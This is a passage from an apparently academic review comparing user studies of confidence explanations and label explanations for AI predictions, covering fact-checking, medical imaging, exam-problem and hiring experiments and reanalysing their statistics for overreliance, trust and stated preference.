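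### Stating confidence and explaining it

"The AI is 90% confident" states the model's confidence without explaining it. The frequency version adds what the 90% is based on, but not which of the patient's details kept the confidence from being higher. A confidence explanation of the kind Chen and colleagues studied would identify those details, perhaps her optimal blood pressure.

In the heart-disease study, Zukerman and Maruf began every label explanation with facts that supported the opposite prediction, then gave the facts that outweighed them. A phrase such as "Even though you have optimal blood pressure" signals uncertainty much as the word "probably" does, so participants had seen something close to a confidence explanation before any confidence figure appeared. Their votes for adding a figure therefore don't show that they wanted the figure explained. The votes may show that people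 want a figure even when they already know some of the evidence against the prediction.

People can also want an uncertainty estimate even if they learn little from it about how the model works. In *Why not both?* (2023), people who saw explanations of a model's predictions did significantly better on tests of how the model worked than people who saw only the predictions. The tests covered which features mattered, what would change a prediction and what the model would predict for a given case. Uncertainty estimates alone brought no such improvement, which makes sense because a figure of 69% doesn't show which words the model relied on.

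To find out whether people value the reasons behind a confidence figure, a study would have to show everyone the figure and only some of them the reasons. Neither Chen's vote nor the ranking of Sun's explanations does this. Chen's study presented the figure and the uncertain words together, and Sun's showed every participant the figure and three sets of reasons.

### What votes, rankings and separate ratings can show

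If most of Chen's workers had found the uncertain words confusing or useless, they would presumably have voted against adding them, so the 71% is reasonable evidence that people don't mind seeing confidence explanations and see some value in them. But it doesn't show how much they value them or what they would give up to have them. That may be enough for a designer who has room for both explanations, but one who has to choose between them needs a head-to-head vote with the options clearly stated.

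Rankings are good at picking up small differences because each person compares the explanations directly, and it doesn't matter whether they judge generously or harshly. But a ranking doesn't show whether someone finds all three explanations useless or all three excellent, since either way they have to put one first unless they declare a tie. First-place shares also depend on how many entries each method has, as they did with Sun's CLUE.

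Ratings by separate groups are closer to ordinary use, where people see only the explanation the designer chose and can't compare it with another. The frequency version's very large lead among people who saw both is therefore a poor guide to how much switching to it would increase users' satisfaction, since users who see only a percentage might not notice anything missing.

Small studies that compare separate groups can't average out the differences between people. Before seeing any confidence information, the percentage group rated their acceptance at 4.56 on average and the frequency group at 5.01, although both had read the same kind of label explanation. If 80% of people would approve of one explanation and 70% of another, a study with one answer per person would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zukerman and Maruf had 28 and 29, so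 they could easily have missed a real preference.

Showing label and confidence explanations to separate groups is also the natural way to compare them when everyone sees the confidence figure. Warren and colleagues used this design in a fact-checking experiment, and participants rated confidence explanations as more helpful than a verdict and confidence figure alone.

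## A direct comparison in fact-checking

Warren and colleagues randomly assigned 208 people to three groups. Seventy read confidence explanations, 69 read verdict explanations, and 69 read a sentence that only repeated the AI's verdict and its certainty. Everyone saw the certainty figure and could open the two short documents the AI had used as evidence. The groups therefore differed only in the explanation, unlike in Le's experiments, where the control group saw no confidence figures.

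The researchers recruited native English speakers through Prolific and asked them to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They then rated how useful the explanation was and ticked the information they based their decision on. At the end, they rated how helpful the explanations were overall and how much they trusted the system.

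Five other people tried out the task beforehand while thinking aloud. The first three had to say whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. They often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers added the time limit and changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction. The last two tried the new version and paid more attention to the AI. Only these five saw all three kinds of text, and their published comments don't include a preference among them. Nobody in the main experiment saw both explanations, so it can't show which people would choose if offered both.

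Warren and colleagues expected the confidence explanations to reduce overreliance more than verdict explanations or the control sentence would, and expected people to find them more useful. Sun's thesis, which includes the study as a chapter, lists both hypotheses, but the results supported neither.

### Three texts about one windmill

For the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into it, the control group read: "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty."

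The verdict explanation gives reasons against the claim. It describes how a meme cut a professor's words short and concludes that the claim "exaggerates and omits important context". It then cites the second document's statement that turbines generate more electricity over their working lives than it takes to produce them.

The confidence explanation instead matches phrases in the evidence with phrases in the claim. Its first reason quotes the headline of the first document, which denies that a professor said a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it. This contradicts the claim, which raises the AI's certainty. The second reason is that the words "never generate" in the same headline agree with the claim, "reducing the AI system's certainty that the claim is False". The third is that "expended to" in the evidence aligns with "invested in building" in the claim, which supposedly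 also lowers the certainty. But people on both sides of the argument agree that building a windmill takes energy. The explanation also omits the second document, which contradicts the claim most plainly.

The model wrote the confidence explanations using CLUE, a method from Sun and colleagues, who had found that its explanations tracked the computed uncertainty only weakly. Warren and colleagues then edited both kinds of explanation by hand. They gave them the same layout and similar lengths, and added information where a text did not account for the selected passages or the certainty percentage. The edits made the comparison fairer, but the texts participants rated were probably somewhat better than the model's own.

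### A true-or-false verdict with 31% certainty

The 31% can't be the probability of "False", because the model would then have picked another label. According to the appendix, the researchers measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy over three labels, including "not enough information", although participants only saw verdicts of true or false.

The appendix doesn't give the formula for turning the entropy into a percentage. With the common conversion, a certainty of 31% means the probability of "False" was between 49% and 74%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as high certainty, which would correspond to a probability of at least 76% for the chosen label.

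Participants could not have known this. According to their instructions, a score of 99% indicates very high confidence that the verdict is correct, and 1% very low confidence. So the confidence explanations had to explain a number that many participants must have mistaken for the chance that the verdict was right.

The certainty figure was also no guide to whether the verdict was right. Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that two of the four high-certainty verdicts were wrong and two of the four low-certainty verdicts were right. The average certainty was 52% for right verdicts and 57% for wrong ones. This design sensibly separates the effect of certainty from that of correctness, but it removes one of the main benefits a confidence explanation could have. With a calibrated model, understanding better why certainty is low would help people decide which answers to check. Here, someone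 who accepted every high-certainty verdict and rejected every low-certainty one would have been right half the time.

### How people rated the explanations

| | Confidence explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Usefulness, high certainty | 5.15 | 5.43 | 5.07 |
| Usefulness, low certainty | 4.81 | 4.80 | 4.33 |
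| Decisions based on the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| Decisions based on the certainty figure | 27.1% | 31.0% | 34.8% |

People rated helpfulness once, at the end, and both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control sentence. They rated usefulness after every claim, and only the verdict explanations scored significantly higher than the control. None of the differences between confidence and verdict explanations was significant.

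The usefulness results do not establish that verdict explanations are better than confidence explanations. The gap is 0.14 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.14 to 0.42, calculated from the published test statistic. The confidence explanations' lead over the control sentence fell just short of statistical significance.

The control group's ratings show that helpfulness ratings can be a poor measure of an explanation. Its members gave 4.70 out of 7 to a sentence that only repeated what was already on the screen. They rated it 5.16 when the AI was right and 4.24 when it was wrong, although only the verdict and the percentage in it changed. People seem to have been rating the AI's answer as much as its explanation. The appendix also labels both 2 and 4 on the helpfulness scale "Somewhat helpful". If participants saw those labels, some who liked the explanations may have given them a 2.

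The verdict and confidence explanations tied when certainty was low, and the verdict explanations were ahead only when it was high. This fits Antorán and colleagues' advice to explain the label when the model is certain, but doesn't support their advice to explain the uncertainty when it isn't. Warren and colleagues report no test of this pattern, however.

Explaining the certainty figure also didn't lead people to use it more. Those who read confidence explanations based 27% of their decisions on the figure, the lowest share of the three groups. They may have felt that the explanation already covered it, or the reasons may have made them take it less seriously.

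### Whether people used the right verdicts

A good explanation should make people more willing to use correct verdicts and less willing to use incorrect ones. The last row of the table combines the two by counting a decision as good if the person used a correct verdict or chose to do more research on an incorrect one.

| Share of verdicts used | Confidence explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
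|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts (overreliance) | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| All verdicts | 51.8% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Good decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |

People in all three groups were much more likely to use the AI's verdict when it was right, and somewhat more likely when its certainty was high. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they used the verdicts overall (*p* = .164) or on how often they used wrong ones (*p* = .307). It also did not affect how confident they felt in their own decisions.

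People given confidence explanations used the fewest wrong verdicts, as Warren and colleagues had predicted, but also the fewest right ones. If the difference is real, the explanations made people more cautious in general without making them noticeably better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The groups' shares of good decisions were within 1.4 points of each other.

The choice to "do more research" also covers both people who spotted that the AI was wrong and people who just felt unsure. Warren and colleagues asked people which it was, but the published results combine the answers. A confidence explanation could therefore have helped some unsure people correctly identify the AI's errors without changing any of the percentages in the table.

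### Reading the evidence instead

Participants relied on the evidence more than on anything the AI told them. All but three of the 208 opened at least some of it. In the control group, 83% opened every document, significantly more than the 55% of those who read confidence explanations and the 57% of those who read verdict explanations.

The people without explanations compensated by reading more, and almost all of their written comments mention using the evidence. This is probably the main reason the explanations made so little difference to decisions. Both kinds of explanation consisted largely of quotations from the two documents, so a person in the control group could find the same passages with two clicks.

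The explanations may still have saved people some work, since those who had them read less and decided about as well. Time spent on each claim would show this more directly, but Warren and colleagues report only an average of 30 minutes for the whole study.

The control group opened more documents, but all three groups reported relying on evidence at similar rates. Participants said they used it in 68% of decisions in the control group, 65% with confidence explanations and 71% with verdict explanations. The researchers had expected people to use explanations more than any other information, but neither group given explanations reported doing so. Those with verdict explanations said they relied more on the evidence, and those with confidence explanations said they relied on evidence and explanations about equally.

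When people based a decision partly on evidence, they used the AI's verdict 50% of the time, compared with 64% when they didn't. Reading evidence may have made people more sceptical, but people who already doubt a verdict also have more reason to check it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Sun also reports that people found the explanations less useful when they used the evidence, but gives averages that show the opposite (5.36 when they used it and 4.73 when they didn't). The two averages are almost certainly swapped, because people used the evidence in about 68% of decisions, and the overall average of 4.93 fits only if 4.73 is the average for those decisions.

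### Reasons that contradict the certainty figure

Some participants found the confidence explanations hard to follow. One wrote that the AI was very helpful on some claims but "very contradictory and confused" on others. The eight explanations, which Sun prints in full, support this complaint. Each contains three reasons, each supposed to raise or lower the AI's certainty in its verdict.

| Claim | AI's verdict | Certainty | Reasons that raise it | Reasons that lower it |
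|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Americans and gun owners support background checks | True (right) | 76% | 3 | 0 |
| A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas | False (right) | 67% | 1 | 2 |
| A scone can equal a third of daily calories | True (right) | 35% | 3 | 0 |
| A windmill could never repay its energy | False (right) | 31% | 1 | 2 |
| All tea bags contain harmful microplastics | True (wrong) | 73% | 0 | 3 |
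| Lagan Valley is among Northern Ireland's least wooded areas | False (wrong) | 78% | 0 | 3 |
| Ronaldo was the only captain without a rainbow armband | True (wrong) | 29% | 0 | 3 |
| The economy is college students' top issue | False (wrong) | 49% | 1 | 2 |

For three of the eight claims, every reason runs counter to the certainty figure it is meant to explain. The AI is only 35% certain about the scone claim, but all three reasons are grounds for being more certain. It is 73% certain about the tea bag claim and 78% certain about the Lagan Valley claim, but all the reasons are grounds for doubt, so they don't explain why the certainty is so high.

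Some of the reasons are confusing too. The evidence about the satanic hotel shows that someone made the pictures with an AI art program, which is a good reason to think the hotel is fake. Yet according to the explanation, this makes the AI less certain that the claim is false. The explanation for the armband claim attributes three quotations to the first document when they come from the second.

The worked examples that the researchers gave the model to imitate may be part of the problem. In one, the AI's verdict is that Churchill did not say a famous line about pessimists. The sample explanation first describes a conflict in the evidence as lowering certainty in the claim, then describes the same kind of conflict as both lowering overall certainty and supporting the verdict "False". When the verdict is "False", more certainty in the claim means less certainty in the verdict, so a model that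 copied this example could easily confuse the two.

The reasons were a much better guide to the AI's mistakes than the certainty figure. For the four wrong verdicts, 11 of the 12 reasons lower the certainty, compared with 4 of 12 for the four right ones. Someone who rejected a verdict whenever all three reasons counted against it, and used it otherwise, would have made a good decision on seven of the eight claims. The certainty explanation for the tea-bag claim quotes the sentence "Yes, but not all tea bags", which is enough to judge the claim. The verdict explanation for the same claim supports the wrong answer on the grounds that most tea bags contain plastic.

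Participants who read the confidence explanations made good decisions only 70% of the time, so they evidently didn't follow this rule consistently. Some did use the explanations in roughly this way, and mentioned using the sources of uncertainty to "judge when to trust the system less". Others may have given more weight to a high certainty figure than to the reasons against it. Results for each claim would help show whether they did, but Warren and colleagues report only averages over groups of claims. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since the study used eight claims and hand-edited texts.

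Verdict explanations could also reveal errors. The explanation for the Lagan Valley claim supports the verdict "False" but quotes a fact-checker's conclusion that the claim is "backed by evidence". One participant wrote that the explanations sometimes made it possible to "spot errors in the AI's logic". Since both kinds of text quoted the evidence and sometimes showed that it conflicted with the verdict, participants may have found them more alike than their names suggest.

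### What size of difference the experiment could detect

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two explanations work equally well. Warren and colleagues chose a sample size that would give them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Given the spread between participants, a medium-sized effect on the use of wrong verdicts would be a gap of about 17 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the three groups.

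Overreliance was 39.5% with verdict explanations and 32.1% with confidence explanations, a gap of 7.4 points. If the true gap were that large, an experiment of this size would find a significant effect of explanation type only about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published test, runs from about −2 to 17 points, so confidence explanations could reduce overreliance substantially or increase it very slightly. A study comparing just the two explanations would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.4-point gap.

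Use of all verdicts, right or wrong, differed by 6 points between the two explanations, with an interval from just below 0 to about 12. The difference is close to significant, so it remains possible that confidence explanations make people more cautious.

To show that the explanations are equivalent, the researchers would have to decide what size of difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. A publisher might care about a 10-point difference in how often its staff accepted wrong verdicts, and these results can't rule out a difference of that size.

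The study has only one claim for each combination of verdict, correctness and certainty level, so any oddity in a single claim affects the results, and adding participants wouldn't fix this. For example, the windmill claim states only that a windmill *could* never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the first document says a badly placed one might not. A careful reader could well decide to do more research, but the study counts this as failing to use a correct verdict.

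The results also come from people who could all see the evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that this helped participants notice flawed explanations, which is plausible, but the experiment can't test the idea because it had no comparison group without the evidence. In a system that showed no evidence, a confidence explanation that quoted "not all tea bags" might be a reader's only warning, and a one-sided verdict explanation could do more harm. A second experiment could test this by hiding the documents from half the participants in each group.

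The study also did not include professional fact-checkers, whose wish to see conflicts in the evidence was part of the reason for developing Sun's CLUE. They might make better use of a list of conflicts than members of the public, or they might find it even less necessary because they would read the sources anyway.

### An inconsistency in the trust results

On a scale from 10 to 50, average trust was 33.4 in the group with confidence explanations, 33.9 in the group with verdict explanations and 32.0 in the group with neither. The differences were not significant.

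Warren and colleagues also looked at whether people who trusted the system more were more likely to use its verdicts. Across all participants, the correlation was positive (*r* = .425). But the correlations they report within the groups are all negative: −.35 with confidence explanations, −.17 with verdict explanations and −.35 with no explanation.

An overall correlation can have the opposite sign to the correlations within groups, but only if the groups have very different averages. Here the groups had such similar averages for both trust and use of the verdicts that differences between groups could move the overall correlation by only about 0.01. If the three negative figures were right, the overall correlation would have to be around −.29.

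That is exactly the correlation Warren and colleagues report between trust and the use of *evidence*. Most likely, the three negative figures describe how trust relates to evidence use in each group, and the researchers attached them to the wrong result. Sun's thesis renames the trust measure "subjective reliance" but repeats all the figures unchanged.

The positive correlation is probably the right one for use of the AI's verdicts, since the regression reported with it agrees. If so, people who trusted the system more used its verdicts more often and relied less on the evidence, which also matches their written comments.

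## Whether stated preferences match trust and decisions

Warren and colleagues' participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than a verdict and certainty figure alone, but their decisions were about as good without the explanations. Most studies of preference don't measure decisions. In Chen's study, 71% of workers voted for confidence explanations, but they never had to decide whether to accept the model's answers. Le's participants trusted the model more after seeing confidence explanations, but they only had to judge how sure the model was. They may have come to trust its right answers more, its wrong answers more, or both.

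### How people can like an explanation that doesn't help them

An explanation can make people trust both right and wrong answers. A fluent paragraph for a wrong answer may sound as good as one for a right answer, especially to someone who can't check the facts. People may also find an explanation interesting but make the same decision they would have made without it. Or it may persuade them only when it fits what they already think, which makes them surer of both their mistaken and their correct opinions.

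The share of answers that people accept doesn't show how good their decisions are. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The table gives invented results for people who see no explanation, explanation A or explanation B.

| | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Overall agreement | Good decisions (of 100) |
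|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39 | 21 | 60% | 58 |
| Explanation A | 55 | 15 | 70% | 80 |
| Explanation B | 42 | 28 | 70% | 54 |

Explanations A and B both raise agreement from 60% to 70%. With A, people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With B, they accept 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and make slightly worse decisions than people with no explanation. People might still rate B as highly as A, because in everyday use they often don't find out which answers were wrong.

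### Experts who saw why a model was unsure about a blood cell

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* reports one of the few experiments that test how a confidence explanation affects trust in right and wrong predictions. Five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells in microscope images. The explanation highlighted the parts of the image that contributed most to the model's uncertainty score. In one example, the model misclassified an immature granulocyte, a white blood cell that hasn't finished developing. The explanation highlighted its indented nucleus, which would be unusual in a mature neutrophil.

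For each of nine images, the experts first saw the cell, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation and said whether it had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence in the prediction, and why. The researchers describe the direction of the changes but give most of the counts only in a chart.

| Prediction | Uncertainty score | Responses | Confidence after the explanation |
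|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | 15 | Tended to rise |
| Wrong | High | 15 | Tended to fall |
| Wrong | Low | 15 | Mixed, with 4 rises |

Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that an uncertainty score alone is not enough to prevent overreliance. However, three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so experts who trusted the score completely would have agreed with wrong predictions in 15 of 30 responses, slightly more than they actually did. At least part of the problem was that the score was misleading, not that the experts ignored it.

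In the first two rows of the table, the uncertainty score already correctly indicated whether the model was right, so the encouraging changes in confidence don't show that the explanations added anything. None of the nine images combined a right prediction with high uncertainty, so a high score always meant that the model was wrong. An explanation that only repeated the score more vividly would have raised confidence when uncertainty was low and lowered it when uncertainty was high, which is the pattern the researchers found. Only the wrong predictions with low uncertainty could show whether the explanations added something, and those results were mixed.

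For each of the four rises in confidence in that row, the expert explained that the highlighted regions matched their own sources of uncertainty. The researchers present this as reassuring, and an expert could reasonably think better of a model that is uncertain about the same things they are. But the question was about confidence in the particular prediction, which was wrong. If an expert and a model are both uncertain about the shape of a nucleus, the expert has little reason to be surer of the classification. The experts seem to have taken agreement about what was doubtful as a sign that the model was competent.

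The experts also didn't report a second time whether they agreed with the prediction, so someone whose confidence fell may still have accepted it. Asking people whether an explanation influenced them may also prompt them to report an influence, and no group looked at the image again without an explanation. With only five experts, one person's habits could account for much of the pattern. Unlike most research on reliance, the study included explanations of confidence, but it had no label explanations for comparison, and the experts didn't say which kind they would prefer.

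### Convincing arguments for right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people whether an explanation helped them and whether the answer was right. The participants were high-school graduates who, unlike Warren's participants, had no documents to check. The problems were in mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem.

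The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 payment. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

- the full text of the model's reasoning;
- a summary of that reasoning, written by another model;
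- an argument that the answer was correct, also written by another model;
- arguments both for and against the answer, from that same second model.

All of these explain or discuss the answer, and nobody saw how confident DeepSeek R1 was. The table shows how often people called the explanation helpful and how often they accepted right and wrong answers. The last column is the difference between the two acceptance rates, so a larger number means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

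| What people saw | Called helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People called the one-sided argument helpful most often, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. They called the full reasoning helpful least often, although they told right answers from wrong ones as well with it as with any other explanation. A designer who chose by these ratings would therefore pick the explanation with which people accepted the most errors.

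The rating question asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped the person understand how the model reached its answer. In 83% of responses, people said the one-sided argument had. But it couldn't show how the model reached its answer, because a different model wrote it afterwards, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct. People seem to have been rating how clear the argument was, or how well they now understood the problem.

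People may also have been rating whether they believed the answer. When they called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so someone who had just decided an answer was wrong would be less inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

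Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Compared with showing only the answer, adding the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8. Adding the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. Both the two-sided arguments and the summaries led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided arguments did.

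Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. One-sided and two-sided arguments differed by 11.1 points in how often people accepted wrong answers, but even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −3 to 25. The difference in helpfulness between the one-sided argument and the full reasoning is much larger and unlikely to be chance. The safest conclusion is that people clearly liked some explanations better than others, but there is no sign of a matching difference in how well they judged the answers.

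### Whether a two-sided argument is a confidence explanation

The two-sided arguments resemble the confidence explanations in Warren's experiment, which also listed reasons on both sides, but they were produced differently. Palod and colleagues gave the second model the problem and the answer, and asked for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. The prompt included neither DeepSeek R1's confidence nor its reasoning, so the second model would argue for and against an answer R1 was almost certain about in much the same way as it would for a guess.

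One example is an integral that DeepSeek R1 solved correctly. The case against the answer is that someone could misapply a symmetry rule, or get −1 instead of 1 in one step and end up with another of the four options. A student might make these mistakes, but they don't show whether the model was unsure or why.

The experiment is still relevant to confidence explanations because it tests how people respond to reasons for doubt. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points compared with one-sided arguments, but they also reduced acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points. As with Warren's confidence explanations, at least part of the effect may just be greater caution.

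The reasons for doubt might help more if they reflected the model's uncertainty. A researcher could have the model answer each problem many times, use the share of matching answers as its confidence, and show reasons for doubt only when that share was low. People would then see few invented objections to answers the model gave every time. This would work only if the model answered less consistently when it was wrong.

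What people already knew also made a difference. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were right in 80.0% of their judgements when they saw only the model's answer, and in 61.5% when they also saw two-sided arguments. Among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, the figures were 47.4% and 64.0%. The first group gave few responses, so the drop may not be real, but a list of possible mistakes could plausibly lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

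### When people feel that they understand the model

*Why not both?* is closer to the question of confidence because three of its four groups saw how sure the model was. The experiment had 112 crowdworkers according to the methods section and 120 according to the abstract. In each of 16 trials, participants read a description of a person, predicted whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right 75% of the time, and balanced them by how sure the model was and how sure people usually were.

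Each group saw everything the previous group saw and more. The second group also saw the probability of the model's prediction. The third also saw the model's recall for each income class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model correctly identifies. The fourth also saw charts that explained the label by showing how much each fact mattered for that person and for the model in general. No group saw an explanation of the model's confidence, or an explanation of the label without a confidence figure.

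| What people saw | Changed their answer when the model disagreed | Right after changing |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50% | 70% |
| Prediction and probability | 37% | 67% |
| The same, with recall | 45% | 58% |
| The same, with label explanations | 34% | 59% |

People who saw at least the probability gave final answers that were significantly more accurate than the model's 75%, but adding recall figures and label explanations didn't improve accuracy further. With more information, people who changed their answers were right less often. Judging by the percentages, though, each group changed only about 40 to 65 answers, so this could be chance. The last two groups had also been more accurate before they got any help, which left them less room to improve.

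After each trial, people rated how well they understood the model's decision-making. Those who saw label explanations gave higher ratings than the two groups who saw only confidence information, but not significantly higher ratings than those who saw only predictions. However, on one question in a test at the end, 64.3% of those who saw label explanations correctly identified which fact had mattered most to the model's prediction for a particular person, while nobody in the other three groups did. The people who saw only predictions had evidently assumed that the model reasoned as they did.

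The researchers suggest that seeing the model's uncertainty made people more modest about how well they understood the model. If so, a confidence display could lower satisfaction by making people's ratings more realistic. In a study that compared only the ratings, this would count against the display.

Trust and reported reliance didn't always match either. In the group with label explanations, people trusted the model's confident predictions 12.3% more than its unsure ones but reported relying on both about equally. Only people shown the probability alone reported relying more on confident predictions, by 19.4%. In 29% of the trials where the person and the model agreed, the person rated their reliance below 3 out of 7. They had often reached the same answer by themselves, so counting agreement as reliance would overstate the model's influence.

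How much people gained from the model depended on their own confidence. In three of the four groups, accuracy rose significantly when the person was unsure and the model was sure. When both were sure, accuracy fell slightly, though the drop was significant only with label explanations. The researchers suspect overreliance. An explanation that supports what someone already believes gives them little reason to reconsider, much like the highlighted regions that matched the blood-cell experts' own doubts.

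People acted on the recall figures without clearly benefiting from them. When the person was unsure and the model was sure, people who saw the recall figures changed their answer in 89% of cases if the model predicted the lower income and in 41% if it predicted the higher one. Without the figures, the rates were 60% and 57%. The researchers treat the 91% recall for the lower-income class as the share of the model's low-income predictions that are correct, but recall is the share of actual low earners that the model identifies. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have a recall of 100% for that class, however many of its predictions were wrong. Participants could easily have made the same mistake as the researchers.

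### Which people an explanation helps

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) examines how the effect of an explanation depends on the model's confidence and on the person. It reanalyses two earlier experiments, one in which 146 people judged loan applications and one in which 96 people judged job applications. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw a local explanation, which showed how much each fact about the applicant had mattered. Others saw a model-centric explanation, which summarised rules or general patterns in the model's behaviour. Both kinds explain the label, and the analysis does not measure which one people preferred.

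When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people decided correctly, and local explanations multiplied those odds by 1.46. The published coefficients imply the following accuracy for the 1,066 decisions in which the AI was right.

| AI's confidence (AI right) | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

This shows that people agreed more with the AI when its confidence was high and when they saw a local explanation. But the AI was right in all of these cases, so people could score well just by agreeing, much as with the yes/no question in Chen's study. Checking whether they did so requires cases where the AI was wrong, and Cau and Spano analysed those only when its confidence was low. They don't report what people did when the AI was wrong with high confidence, when a confidence figure could do the most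 harm.

For the wrong recommendations that the researchers did analyse, the effect of explanation type depended on need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the explanation was local rather than model-centric, people with a low score copied the AI's mistake less often (about 11%, down from 28%), and people with a high score copied it more often (about 24%, up from 17%). For the hiring task, however, the researchers' coefficients imply a fall from 81% to 62% for low scorers and a rise from 67% to 80% for high scorers. The reported percentages may describe the loan task, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

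The finding is also fragile, because it rests on 133 decisions and a *p*-value of .041. The loan task alone should have produced about 290 such decisions, since each of its 146 participants saw eight recommendations balanced by correctness and confidence, so the analysis seems to have left out many of them. If the finding is right, a benefit for some people and harm to others could cancel out in an average, and an experiment could find no overall difference between confidence and label explanations even though both effects were present. Warren and colleagues' results could include this pattern, but they don't break them down by this trait.

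### Explanations that felt useful in fact-checking

The clearest case of people liking explanations more than they benefited from them comes from a larger fact-checking experiment. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, analysed 406 participants who judged whether news articles were true with the help of an AI's truthfulness rating. They divided them into three groups:

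- 133 people saw only the article, details such as its source and date, and the AI's rating;
- 140 also saw a readability score and highlights on claims worth checking and on emotional language;
- 133 saw a short written explanation of why the article was true or false.

The highlights and the written explanations explain the label rather than the AI's confidence. People found the AI's output clearer and more useful with explanations, but their decisions did not improve consistently, and some became overconfident. The group with written explanations had the highest median accuracy, but its members also differed more from one another. Schmitt and colleagues think the written explanations left more room for individual interpretation.

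Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) reported a more positive result for accuracy in an earlier paper, *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, apparently on the same experiment. They found that written explanations improved the performance of the 406 crowdworkers but not of 27 journalists with experience in detecting disinformation. Explanations also raised trust and ratings of usefulness and clarity. When the AI was wrong, however, they could lead crowdworkers to trust it blindly. Both findings can be true, because better decisions on the articles the AI rated correctly can outweigh worse ones on the articles it got wrong. Whether explanations help overall would then depend on how often the AI is wrong.

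The researchers based the written explanations on the work of professional fact-checkers at the website Snopes, to simulate what an ideal system might produce. No model wrote any of the explanations. This makes the blind trust more worrying, because a language model's poor writing can't have caused it. It also means the gain in accuracy may be larger than a real system would achieve.

Of the participants in these studies, the journalists are most like the professional fact-checkers for whom Sun and colleagues designed their confidence explanations. There were 27 journalists across three versions, or about nine per version if they were split evenly, so the researchers could have detected only a very large effect on the journalists' accuracy.
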